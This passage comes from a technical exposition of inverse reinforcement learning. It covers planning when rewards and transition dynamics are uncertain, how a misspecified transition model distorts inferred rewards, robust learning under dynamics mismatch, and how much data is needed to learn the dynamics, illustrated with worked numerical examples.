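Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with one state and two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If both possibilities are equally likely, each action has a mean reward of 0.5. With γ = 0.95, every policy that ignores the observed rewards then has an expected return of 10. An agent that observes its rewards can try one action and switch if the reward is 0, which gives an expected return of 0.5 + 0.95/0.05 = 19.5.

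An apprentice usually can't see the demonstrator's reward, but it may be able to ask for help. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) presents a method that finds the starting state from which the apprentice's current policy has the highest value at risk, now measured on its losses. The apprentice asks the demonstrator what to do there, updates its posterior, and repeats until the risk is below a threshold from every starting state.

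Resolving uncertainty about the reward is useful only where it affects what the apprentice should do. On a grid with coloured cells of unknown reward, an older method queried states where the demonstrator's action was most uncertain. Its second query was about a state next to a blue cell, although every route from there crossed blue. The risk-aware method queried a state next to a yellow cell, where the answer could change the route.

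### Averaging uncertain dynamics

Now suppose that the apprentice is unsure of T as well. The value of a policy is η_T · R, where the subscript is a reminder that the occupancy depends on T. To plan with a single average model, the apprentice would have to make two substitutions:

E[η_T · R] → E[η_T] · E[R] → η_{E[T]} · E[R]

Replacing the average of occupancy times reward with the product of their averages is safe if occupancies and rewards are uncorrelated. Replacing the average occupancy with the occupancy under average dynamics is safe if occupancy is linear in T. Neither condition holds in general, and either replacement can cause errors on its own.

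As in the two-state example, the nonlinearity causes errors even when the reward is certain, and these errors can change a decision. Suppose a machine pays 1 per step and, after each step, keeps running with a fixed probability p. Once it stops, it pays nothing more. Its value is 1/(1 − γp). The apprentice knows that p is either 0.5 or 1, with equal odds, and γ = 0.95:

| Calculation | Value of the machine |
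|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.90 |
| p = 1 | 20 |
| Average of the two values | 10.95 |
| Value at the average probability, p = 0.75 | 3.48 |

The apprentice should refuse a sure 5 offered in place of the machine. A planner that uses the average probability would accept it and lose 5.95 in expectation.

Using the average probability gives the wrong answer because the same unknown p applies at every step. A machine with p = 0.75 has only a 6 per cent chance of still running after ten steps. The real machine has a chance of just over 50 per cent, because it never stops if p = 1. The average would be right for a single step, or if a new p were drawn at every step.

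The error can also make a plan look safer than it is. If the machine gives a reward of −1 per step, the planner calculates an expected loss of 3.48 when the correct figure is 10.95, so it would run the machine rather than accept a loss of 5 to avoid it.

### Behaviour links the reward to the dynamics

The other substitution can fail even in a single step. Suppose that, at the fork, the probability q of reaching the town is either 0.9 or 0.5, and x is either −10 or −2. The traveller knows both values, but the observer initially considers all four combinations equally likely, so q and x are independent under the observer's prior.

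The observer now learns that the traveller would give up exactly 1 unit of reward for a pair of boots that make the swamp harmless, with a reward of 0. The boots are worth (1 − q) × (−x), the probability of ending up in the swamp multiplied by the damage. Only two combinations give 1:

| q | x | Swamp's contribution to the footpath's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −10 | 0.1 × −10 = −1 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 × −2 = −1 |

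These are equally likely, so the swamp's expected contribution is −1. Multiplying the average probability of ending up in the swamp, 0.3, by the average x, −6, gives −1.8. The difference of 0.8 is the covariance between that probability and x.

The observer knew the contribution exactly but lost that knowledge by averaging its two parts separately. Including the town, the footpath is worth −0.3 on average, but the separate averages give −1.1. If the alternative were a night in the open worth −0.7, a planner using the separate averages would wrongly choose to sleep outside.

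This is likely to be common in inverse reinforcement learning. As with Zurcher's breakdowns, choices depend on expected values, not on probabilities and rewards separately. Behaviour that narrows down an expected value therefore tends to make the observer's beliefs about probabilities and rewards depend on each other, even if the prior treated them as independent.

For a single step, the planner can easily fix this by computing the expected immediate reward separately for each combination and then averaging the results. Over several steps, this isn't enough, because the dynamics also determine which rewards come later.

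### What correct planning requires

The mean-reward theorem still holds for any one T. An apprentice that cares only about expected value, and gets no direct evidence about the reward, can therefore replace R with its mean given T:

E[η_T · R] = E[ η_T · E[R | T] ]

The apprentice needs to pair each possible T with its own mean reward. To evaluate a fixed policy, it can solve one linear system for each sampled T and average the values. With 1,000 samples, this takes about 1,000 times as much computation as with known dynamics, which is often feasible.

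Finding the best policy is much harder when the dynamics are uncertain. If only the reward is uncertain, it requires solving one ordinary MDP. Grand-Clément reports that the problem is NP-hard with a known reward and just two equally likely transition models.

Ordinary planning assumes that each state has a value that doesn't depend on how the agent got there. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) points out that when the model is unknown, the value function no longer gives the value of being in a state. That value depends on which dynamics are right, and the agent's path to the state is evidence about that.

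An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows the effect. An agent with discount factor γ = 0.5 has two levers, only one of which does anything. In one possible world the left lever works and gives a reward of 1, and in the other the right lever works and gives 4. Either reward ends the task. If the two worlds are equally likely, the best policy that ignores the past always pulls the right lever and has an expected return of 2. An agent that pulls the right lever once and switches if nothing happens gets 4 in one world and 0.5 in the other, or 2.25 on average.

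An agent can act for a long time without observing a reward, but it observes the result of every action. The best plan therefore accounts for what the agent will learn about the dynamics T as it acts. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes policies that depend on both the state and the agent's current belief about T, which the agent updates after every transition.

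Updating also corrects the error with the machine. The agent initially gives the machine a 0.75 probability of continuing to run. This probability rises to 0.83 after one success and 0.9 after two. A planner that multiplies these changing probabilities gets the correct value of 10.95.

The agent has to plan for every belief it might reach. With two actions and three possible next states, each step has six possible continuations, so there are about 60 million histories after ten steps. Some histories lead to the same belief, but exact planning still soon becomes infeasible.

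The belief must also cover the reward, because transitions can now be evidence about it. Suppose the apprentice has learned about the boots, walks without them and lands in the swamp. The probability that q = 0.5 rises from 50 to 83 per cent, and so does the probability that x is only −2. If the apprentice can't observe the traveller's reward directly, falling into the swamp should make it think the swamp is milder than it had thought. That conclusion is correct only if the traveller knew q.

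Posterior sampling requires less computation. The agent draws one complete model from its posterior, follows the best policy for that model for an episode, updates the posterior, and draws again. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a version that allows any correlation between rewards and transitions. Each draw keeps the reward and dynamics paired and requires only ordinary planning.

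However, a single draw can lead to a poor decision. In a one-off choice between the machine and a sure 5, the agent would draw p = 0.5 half the time and take the 5, giving it an expected value of 7.98, compared with 10.95 for always choosing the machine. The agent makes up for such mistakes by learning over many episodes, but in the 2026 analysis it can learn from observed rewards, which an apprentice usually lacks.

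Another option is to plan for the worst case. If only the reward is uncertain and there is a finite list of possible reward functions, Grand-Clément shows that this can be done with one linear program. With uncertain dynamics, the standard efficient methods assume that the transition probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states.

If the planner also lets rewards vary independently of the dynamics, it loses the link between them that was inferred from behaviour. At the fork, it would have to guard against q = 0.5 together with x = −10. The swamp's contribution would then be −5, although the observer knows that it is −1. But if the planner keeps the link, the worst case can be hard to compute. Grand-Clément proves that finding it for even one fixed policy is NP-hard in general when the possible pairs of rewards and dynamics form a continuous set.

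## How a wrong transition model distorts the inferred reward

An observer who is unsure of the dynamics can keep several possibilities open. Most inference methods instead take one T as given, and the recorded choices may give no sign that it is wrong. Three situations are easy to confuse:

- The observer is wrong about the world. The demonstrator knows how the environment works, but the observer interprets their behaviour with a faulty model.
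- The demonstrator is wrong about the world. The observer's model is accurate, but the demonstrator acted on false beliefs.
- Nobody is wrong, but the world changes. The observer infers the reward under one set of dynamics and uses it under another.

Even an observer who makes no mistakes can be misled when the environment changes, because rewards that explain the old behaviour equally well may favour opposite actions in the new environment. If the observer's transition model is wrong, the true reward can seem incompatible with the behaviour it produced.

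### A traveller who trusts the footpath

Suppose the traveller at the fork believes that the footpath leads to town with probability 0.99, but the observer assumes that the traveller believes the probability is 0.9. If the traveller takes the footpath, an observer who assumes perfect optimality concludes, as before, that the swamp's reward x is at least −4. But the traveller compared 0.99 + 0.01x with 0.5, so we can infer only that x is at least −49. If x is really −40, the observer is certain that x does not have its true value.

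A Bayesian observer also goes wrong. Suppose again that α = 5 and that x is equally likely to be −2 or −10:

| Swamp's reward | Probability of walking if the traveller believes 0.9 | Probability of walking if the traveller believes 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.731 | 0.913 |
| −10 | 0.047 | 0.875 |

The observer who uses the middle column assigns a probability of 94 per cent to x = −2 after seeing one walk. The correct probability, from the last column, is 51 per cent. The walk provides almost no evidence about x, because a traveller who thinks there is hardly any risk of ending up in the swamp will usually walk whichever reward the swamp has.

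More data makes the observer more confident without correcting the error. If x = −10, the overconfident traveller walks on 87.5 per cent of days. An observer who considers every possible x and watches for years will settle on x = −0.1, the value at which a traveller who believed the probability was 0.9 would walk equally often. The observer correctly infers that the traveller values the footpath at 0.89, but uses the wrong probabilities to work out x from that value.

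Let p be the traveller's probability of ending up in the swamp and p' the probability that the observer assumes. The inferred reward x' then satisfies

1 − x' = (p / p') × (1 − x).

The town's reward is 1, so the observer misjudges how much worse the swamp is than the town by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the observer assumes a 0.9 chance of reaching the town, the results are:

| Traveller's belief about reaching the town | Inferred reward if x = −2 | Inferred reward if x = −10 |
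|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −14 | −54 |
| 0.89 | −2.3 | −11.1 |
| 0.91 | −1.7 | −8.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Errors about rare outcomes distort the inferred reward most. Raising the probability of avoiding the swamp from 0.90 to 0.99 makes ending up there ten times less likely, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.59, also nine percentage points, makes it only 18 per cent less likely.

### Who is wrong matters when the observer acts

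The inferred reward depends only on the gap between the traveller's belief and the observer's assumption about it, so it is the same whichever of them is right. The difference appears when the observer has to act. Suppose x = −10 and the observer has inferred −0.1. The observer calculates that the footpath is worth 0.89, compared with 0.5 for the ferry, and walks:

| Who is wrong | Actual chance of reaching the town | Actual value of the footpath | Result of walking instead of taking the ferry |
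|---|---|---|---|
| The observer | 0.99 | 0.89 | Gains 0.39 |
| The traveller | 0.9 | −0.1 | Loses 0.6 |

When only the observer's transition model is wrong, the error in the inferred reward exactly offsets the error in the model, so the observer still calculates the traveller's values correctly. But the errors only cancel at the same fork. On another path, with a known 30 per cent risk of ending up in the swamp, the observer would calculate a value of 0.67 when the actual value is −2.3.

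Because the errors can cancel, correcting only one of them can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the traveller correctly believes the probability is 0.9 and has x = −2, while the observer assumes 0.99. The observer infers x = −29, calculates that the footpath is worth 0.7, and rightly walks. Later the observer learns that the true probability is 0.9 but keeps the old reward. The footpath now seems to be worth −2, so the observer wrongly switches to the ferry. An observer who corrects the transition model therefore needs to infer the reward again.

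### When is an inferred reward close enough?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study such errors in general. They treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The demonstrator has a true reward R\* and behaves according to one such function, g, so the observer sees the policy g(R\*). The observer assumes a function f and looks for a reward R' with f(R') = g(R\*). If f and g differ, the observer's model is misspecified. Both functions depend on the dynamics, so a wrong T is one kind of misspecification.

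The 2023 paper's main test is whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. A model f is robust to g if it passes this test for every possible true reward, both when the behaviour comes from g and when it comes from f. The second case excludes models that pass only because two errors happen to cancel. The model f must also be able to produce every policy that g can.

The Boltzmann rule tolerates many errors by this standard. Skalse and Abate prove that it leads to the right optimal policies for any demonstrator who takes every action at least sometimes and the best actions most often. An overconfident traveller with x = −2 meets this condition, because the footpath is the better choice whether the chance of reaching the town is 0.9 or 0.99. With x = −10 and a true chance of 0.9, the traveller does not meet it, because they walk on most days even though the ferry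 would be better.

A pass-or-fail test can't distinguish small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a distance called STARC, which compares how two rewards rank policies. It takes three steps to compute:

1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, and keep the smallest. This removes everything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies.
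2. Divide each result by its length, so that the scale of the reward doesn't matter.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It is 0.5 between any reward that has preferences and one that is indifferent between all policies. (The paper also describes 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, but the formula gives about 0.71 for those.)

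The distance depends on the dynamics used to rank the policies. The fork has only two actions to rank. If the chance of reaching the town is 0.9, the rewards −10 and −0.1 are at distance 1, because only the traveller with −0.1 should walk. If the chance is 0.99, both travellers should walk, so the distance is 0.

A small distance guarantees that acting on the wrong reward loses little true reward, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, there is some pair of policies for which choosing by the wrong reward loses a lot.

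Skalse and Abate use this distance to state exactly which errors the Boltzmann and softmax models are robust to. The demonstrator's behaviour must be what the observer's model predicts for a slightly different reward. To keep the distance within ε, the part of the reward that affects rankings may change by up to sin(2 arcsin ε) of its length, which is about 20 per cent for ε = 0.1. The bound in the 2024 paper is half as large because of a slip, which Skalse and Abate correct in their longer article on partial identifiability.

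### Why even a tiny error removes the guarantee

The 2023 paper proves that if the observer's T differs from the demonstrator's at even one state and action, no behavioural model that S'-redistribution leaves unchanged is robust. These models include perfect optimality, the Boltzmann rule and the softmax model. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that, however close the two transition models are, the observer can't be sure of getting within any distance below 0.5 of the true reward. They had earlier expected the damage to be limited, since two nearly identical transition models would "presumably" lead to similar optimal policies.

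The fork shows how the proof works. Set the ferry's reward to 0, and consider two travellers who both believe that the footpath reaches the town with probability 0.99. One values the town at 1 and the swamp at −99, and the other values them at −1 and 99. Both value the footpath at 0, so they are indifferent between it and the ferry and behave identically.

If the true probability is 0.9, the footpath is worth −9 to the traveller who hates the swamp and 9 to the one who loves it. Their rewards are a distance of 1 apart. The observer sees the same behaviour from both travellers and so must infer the same reward for both, but any single reward is at least 0.5 away from one of the two true rewards. The threshold comes from this argument.

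A smaller error doesn't solve the problem. If both travellers believe the probability is 0.901, they are indifferent when the swamp reward is −9.1 for one and 9.1 for the other. The footpath's true value is then only about −0.01 for the first and 0.01 for the second, but their rankings are still opposite, and multiplying both rewards by 1,000 would make the stakes high again.

The underlying problem in this example is that opposite rewards lead to the same behaviour, so even an observer who knew exactly what the travellers believed would fail to infer the reward.

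The error comes entirely from the observer's transition model only when the demonstrator's model is correct and the observer's is wrong. If the observer had the correct model too, they could recover the true ranking of policies exactly from a softmax or Boltzmann policy. The wrong model makes the observer treat some rewards as interchangeable even though they rank policies in opposite orders in the real environment. In this case, the proof rules out guaranteeing any distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards.

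Skalse and Abate also give an example on a grid whose edges wrap around. On slippery ground, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If the rewards for going left are the same with the signs reversed, the two reward functions are equivalent on slippery ground. On firm ground, where the agent always moves straight, the first rewards it for going right and the second for going left.

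### The discount factor and the rationality parameter

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for the discount factor, with the same threshold of 0.5. It holds whenever the agent's actions affect what happens next, and the proof uses potential shaping instead of redistribution. Suppose an agent can go to its destination directly or detour through an intermediate stop. Adding 90 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting 100 from the reward for continuing leaves the detour's value unchanged when γ = 0.9, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. When γ = 0.89, the same changes make the detour worth 1 more, and larger changes would have a larger effect.

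This is a problem because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) include a related error. A short-sighted demonstrator heads for a poor reward because a better one is too far away to consider. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the poor reward is nearly as good as the better one.

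A wrong rationality parameter α does much less harm. Under both the Boltzmann and softmax models, it multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to observers who watch a demonstrator in several environments and then use the reward in a new one. If a nearby reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour in all the environments, the inferred reward transfers as well as the demonstrator's own performance allows, apart from the usual estimation error. A wrong α is one such case, and the demonstrator's shortfall grows with the square of the error.

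The overconfident traveller doesn't fit this assumption. They act as if x were −0.1 at the fork they misjudge and −10 at forks they know well, so no single reward explains all their choices. An observer who has watched several forks could at least tell from this conflict that something is wrong with the model.

### What the worst case leaves open

These theorems show that an observer who makes no assumptions about the reward has no guarantee, but they don't show that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single pair of rewards is enough to rule out robustness, even if the inference works well for almost all others. Their analysis also assumes unlimited data and includes no experiments.

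The distortion is much milder in the fork with known rewards for the inn and the town. If the traveller believes 0.91 instead of 0.9 and x = −2, the observer infers −1.7. The inferred reward changes linearly with the traveller's belief, so a small error in the belief causes only a small error in the reward. The pairs of opposite rewards in the proof can't arise here, because the observer already knows the town's reward. Skalse and Abate make a similar point about restricted sets of rewards. For instance, if the reward is zero everywhere except on a single transition, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

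Skalse and Abate also prove in the 2024 paper that no continuous behavioural model, including the softmax and Boltzmann models, is robust to small changes in the observed policy. This applies even to an observer who has exactly the right model but has to estimate action frequencies from a finite record. The standard is strict, and a model can fail it even when the resulting losses are very small. For example, if the footpath is worth 0.0001 more than the ferry, a traveller with α = 5 walks 50.01 per cent of the time, and if it is worth 0.0001 less, 49.99 per cent. No realistic amount of data would separate the two cases, and their rewards are at distance 1, but a traveller loses only 0.0001 if they are confused.

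Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also find that small, adversarially chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they prove that, under further assumptions, this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, and they support this with simulated and human data.

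Skalse and Abate object that these assumptions include a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and a technical condition that may not hold in typical cases. They also object to measuring errors by the ordinary distance between rewards, since two rewards can be very close and still rank policies in opposite orders. These objections are fair for unrestricted rewards but much weaker when outside knowledge fixes most of the reward, as at the fork, so how much of the reward is already known matters more than the choice of theorem.

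The simulations in *Human irrationality* suggest that misspecification can also make reward inference less accurate in ordinary cases. Some of the simulated demonstrators had distorted beliefs about transitions, such as an exaggerated sense of control. The experiment compared an observer who knew each demonstrator's type of irrationality with one who always assumed Boltzmann rationality, on random MDPs and in a simulated driving task. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy far more than the irrationality itself did. An observer who knows about a bias can allow for it, and some biases make behaviour more informative about the reward.

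### How much an apprentice can lose

An apprentice needs a good policy but may not need its inferred reward to be right. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021) give a guarantee for the policy in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. They study an apprentice that knows its own dynamics but not those the demonstrator faced, such as a self-driving car that learns from recordings of a different model of car. The apprentice uses the maximum causal entropy method to match the demonstrator's state occupancy in its own environment.

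Let d be the largest mismatch for any state and action, measured by adding up the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities. Compared with learning from a demonstrator in its own environment, the apprentice loses at most

γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward in any state.

When the reward depends only on the state, an apprentice that matches the demonstrator's occupancy earns exactly what the demonstrator earned. Its loss is therefore the difference between the best achievable values in the two environments, which is small when the environments are similar. The bound holds even if the apprentice doesn't identify the right reward, so it is consistent with the negative results of Skalse and Abate.

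The bound becomes weak when the agent looks far ahead. If a probability is off by one percentage point, then d = 0.02. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the apprentice loses at most 1.8 out of a range of 20. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 out of 200, which is almost no guarantee.

Viano and colleagues give an example in which a mismatch in transitions lowers the apprentice's reward. An agent can try for a good state, with a reward of 1 at every later step, or go to a bad one, with a reward of −1. The demonstrator always tries for the good state but ends up in the bad one 10 per cent of the time, while the apprentice's attempts always succeed. To match the demonstrator's occupancy, the apprentice deliberately goes to the bad state 10 per cent of the time, as if the demonstrator had chosen to go there.

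With γ = 0.9, the apprentice loses 1.8 out of a possible 9 as a result. Viano and colleagues' bound on this loss is 18, ten times the actual figure, although they present the example as proof that the bound is tight. The loss comes much closer to the bound when the risk recurs at every step. If the demonstrator starts in the good state and has a 0.1 per cent chance of slipping permanently into the bad one at each step, the apprentice loses 0.178, and the bound is 0.18.

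The bound also assumes that the apprentice can match the demonstrator. If the apprentice's best action reaches a goal 90 per cent of the time, it can't match a demonstrator who always reaches it. Viano and colleagues' condition for when matching is possible doesn't rule out such cases, because it requires a set of linear equations to have a solution but doesn't require the probabilities to be non-negative. In this example, the solution may be to take the action with probability 1.11 and the alternative with probability −0.11.

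Robots that learn from people often face this problem. According to *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of learning from demonstrations, a robot may have no action that reproduces a human's movement because its motors differ from human muscles. One remedy is to train a model to identify which movements the robot can make, and to give less weight to demonstrations that include movements it can't. Such a model can be hard to learn accurately.

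### Learning against an opponent

Viano and colleagues propose a robust version of the maximum causal entropy method. At each step of training, an opponent takes control with a fixed probability and makes the move that is worst for the apprentice under the current reward estimate. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the apprentice and the opponent together match the demonstrator's occupancy. After training, the apprentice acts alone.

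In the example with the good and bad states, the right strength for the opponent is 10 per cent. The opponent then accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the apprentice can always try for the good one, and its loss falls to zero. The method works here because it attributes the demonstrator's failures to interference instead of preferences.

In general, the bound on the robust method's loss is larger than the standard method's, because it includes an extra term for the opponent's strength. The opponent can choose only from the apprentice's own actions, so training doesn't cover every error of a given size in the dynamics.

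The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments. Viano and colleagues tested it on four grids with different rewards and on a fifth where the reward depended on the distance to coloured objects. They made the dynamics noisy by sending the agent to a random cell with a probability of 0 to 20 per cent for the demonstrator and 0 to 10 per cent for the apprentice.

The standard method's performance declined steadily as the demonstrator's environment became noisier. The robust method's performance stayed close to that of an ideal apprentice that knew the true reward. When the demonstrator's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one because it was too cautious. A version of the robust method for continuous states and actions also outperformed its standard counterpart on a continuous grid.

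These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the main comparison uses whichever opponent strength performed best in each environment. An apprentice without access to the true reward couldn't choose it that way. If the opponent is too weak, performance declines as the mismatch grows, much as it does for the standard method. If it is too strong, the apprentice performs slightly worse because it is too cautious. Viano and colleagues recommend setting the strength to half the estimated distance between the two transition models, so the user still needs a rough idea of the demonstrator's dynamics.

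*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) applies worst-case reasoning to systems that select from a family of pre-learned policies. The method chooses the policy that best imitates the demonstrator under the least favourable transition model within a set distance of the original. It needs only recordings from the original environment. However, its objective keeps the demonstrator's policy fixed while the dynamics vary. This prepares the apprentice for states the demonstrator seldom visited, but not for changes in dynamics that would have led the demonstrator to act differently.

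### When the observer can't see the state

A wrong transition model can also distort a reward inferred from comparisons instead of demonstrations. Zolnouri and Cayci's *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a setting where people compare pairs of interactions with a system such as a chatbot. The reward depends on hidden facts, such as what a user wants or believes. The observer has to estimate these facts from the conversation using a learned model of how they change, so errors in the model lead to errors in the estimates and then in the inferred reward.

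Zolnouri and Cayci split the resulting bound on the reward error into parts. Collecting more human comparisons shrinks the part due to limited comparisons but not the part due to the wrong dynamics, just as watching the overconfident traveller for longer doesn't bring the observer closer to the truth.

Each step of a conversation adds an error to the estimated state, but older errors may fade. Zolnouri and Cayci's guarantee requires older errors to shrink on average by a factor c below 1 at every step. The total error is then at most 1/(1 − c) times the error from a single step, or twice that error when c = 0.5.

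This condition is demanding. It depends on how much the next-state probabilities overlap for different current states, and on how much the observations overlap for different states. If the observations from any two states overlap by at least half, the next-state probabilities from any two current states must overlap by more than 60 per cent. A user's goals often persist through a whole conversation, and when they do, an early misunderstanding may not fade fast enough for the guarantee to apply.

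## Learning the dynamics from observed transitions

An observer usually has to learn the transition dynamics, T, from a record of which state each action led to. For example, with enough recorded walks on the footpath, the observer can estimate the probability of reaching town from the fraction of walks that ended there.

Such counts show how the environment works, but the demonstrator acted on how they *believed* it works. Economists connect the two by assuming rational expectations, which means that the demonstrator's beliefs about transitions equal the actual probabilities. The observer can then estimate T from the record and treat it as the T the demonstrator had in mind. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. It is false for the overconfident traveller, and counting arrivals would not reveal that.

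The demonstrator's choices alone cannot determine the transition probabilities T. With 100 states and two actions, the policy has 100 independent numbers, while T has 19,800. Nearly all the information about the dynamics therefore has to come from the recorded transitions.

### Counting transitions

A simple approach is to estimate T(s'|s, a) as the fraction of times that action a in state s led to s', and then run a standard method with that estimate. The estimate is less reliable for actions the demonstrator avoids, because the data include few of their transitions, but the observer still has to compare every choice with those actions.

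Suppose an observer watches the traveller at the fork for 1,000 days, with α = 5 and a true 0.1 probability of ending up in the swamp. The last column shows what the observer infers if the estimated probability is one standard error too low or too high:

| Swamp's reward | Days walked | Standard error of the swamp's probability | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 731 | 0.011 | −2.4 to −1.7 |
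| −10 | 47 | 0.044 | −18.6 to −6.7 |

Almost all the uncertainty in the second row comes from the dynamics. If the observer knew the 0.1 exactly, the sampling error in how often the traveller walks would shift the inferred reward by only about 0.3.

A more rational demonstrator makes this worse. With α = 20 and a swamp worth −10, the traveller walks about once in 163,000 days, so the observer will probably never see where the footpath leads and will have to guess. If the observer guesses that the footpath has a 0.5 chance of reaching the town, a traveller always taking the ferry implies only that the swamp's reward is at most 0. With the true chance of 0.9, the same behaviour would imply that the reward is at most −4.

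An observer who can experiment can learn the dynamics without depending on the traveller. After the observer makes 1,000 trial walks, the range in the second row narrows to between −11.2 and −9.0. Researchers call this the online setting. In the offline setting, the observer has only a fixed record.

Counting fails entirely when the states are continuous, because no state occurs twice. Economists usually assume a formula for T instead, for example that each variable equals a fixed fraction of its previous value plus noise. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) warn in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the inferred reward may depend on such choices. A flexible estimate of T avoids the formula, but it converges slowly, and so does the reward that a standard method infers from it.

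### From an error in T to an error in the feasible set

The formula for the feasible set shows directly what a wrong T does to it. Each feasible reward comes from some choice of values V and penalties A:

R(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − γ Σ T(s'|s, a) V(s')

Keep V and A, and replace T with the estimate T̂. The result is a reward that makes the same policy optimal under T̂, so it belongs to the estimated feasible set. It differs from the original reward by

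γ Σ [T(s'|s, a) − T̂(s'|s, a)] V(s').

Every reward function in the true set therefore has a neighbour in the estimated set, and vice versa. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and d is the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities, neighbours differ by at most γd/(1 − γ). Misplacing one percentage point of probability makes d = 0.02. With γ = 0.9, the distance is then at most 0.18. With γ = 0.99, it can reach 1.98, almost the whole range of possible rewards.

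This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that an arbitrarily small error in T removes any guarantee about the inferred reward. The estimated set contains a reward close to the true one, but the observer doesn't know which member that is. An observer who picks a different member can end up with a very different reward, as could happen even with the right T.

The argument also assumes that the observer knows which actions the demonstrator takes in every state, since those are the actions with no penalty. A mistake in even one state can cause a large error, because the estimated set may then exclude rewards that strongly favour the action the demonstrator actually takes there.

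### How much exploration is enough

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), study an observer who has recorded demonstrations and can explore the environment. Each episode lasts H steps, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. They show that the difficult part of the problem changes as the state space grows.

Lazzati and colleagues first replace the feasible set, which excludes a reward function however narrowly it fails, with a score. The score is how much the demonstrator loses, under that reward function, compared with the best policy. In their example, someone who can choose a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup always eats the muffin, and the true rewards are 1, 0.99 and −1. A reward function that values the muffin at 0.99, the cake at 1 and the soup at −1 is nearly right, but the feasible set excludes it. Its score is 0.01, while a reward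 function that gives the soup 1 and the other two −1 scores 2.

The score evaluates only the demonstrated choice. A reward that values the muffin at 0.99, the cake at −1 and the soup at 1 also scores 0.01, although its value for the soup is badly wrong. An observer who has only seen someone eat muffins can't do better than that.

For problems with S states and A actions small enough for a table, scoring rewards to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, requires in the worst case a number of episodes of order

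H³SA/ε² · (S + log(1/δ)).

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, achieves this up to logarithmic factors. The number of states appears twice in the formula because the observer has to learn a distribution over next states for each state and action. With 100 states, two actions, ten steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 20 million episodes before constant factors. Few applications could collect that many, although typical problems may need far fewer than this worst case.

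Lazzati and colleagues prove the same worst-case rate for reward-free exploration, in which a program explores before it is given a reward to maximize. In the worst case, an observer who doesn't know the dynamics therefore needs as much exploration as a program learning to plan for any reward.

When the state space is very large, the observer needs some structure that connects the states. Lazzati and colleagues assume a linear MDP, in which the reward and the next-state probabilities are both weighted sums of d known features of each state and action. If the observer also knows the demonstrator's policy, the number of exploratory episodes needed to learn the feasible set has an upper bound that does not depend on the number of states. The bound is of order H⁵d/ε² · (d + log(1/δ)), up to logarithmic factors.

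If the observer has to learn the policy from samples of the demonstrator's behaviour, however, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the demonstrator never randomises and the observer can ask what the demonstrator would do in any state. The features connect the transitions of different states but not the demonstrator's choices, and the feasible set depends on each choice. So in large problems the policy may be harder to learn than the dynamics.

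The graded score avoids this obstacle. When the reward is linear in the features, the demonstrator's value depends only on their feature expectations, which the observer can estimate by averaging over demonstrations, without knowing what the demonstrator does in every state. The number of samples CATY-IRL needs in linear MDPs therefore doesn't depend on the number of states.

No comparable bound can hold offline without a condition on the data. If the record contains no walks, adding more ferry rides provides no information about the footpath. Offline guarantees therefore include a coverage condition, a requirement on how often the record must contain the transitions that the inference relies on.

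### Replacing probabilities with averages

Some methods never estimate T. Reinforcement learning researchers call them model-free, meaning that they use the recorded transitions directly.

An early way to do this was to make T cancel. Boularias, Kober and Peters proposed relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2011. In its simplest form, it uses the 2008 path model, in which a path's probability includes the probabilities of its transitions. If the observer has paths recorded under another policy with known action probabilities, each path's probability under that policy contains the same transition terms, so they cancel in the ratio of the path's probabilities under the model and the policy. The observer can then reweight the recorded paths by this ratio to predict the features of reward-seeking behaviour. But when transitions are random, the method shares the path model's flaw,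 which kept the traveller walking however bad the swamp was.

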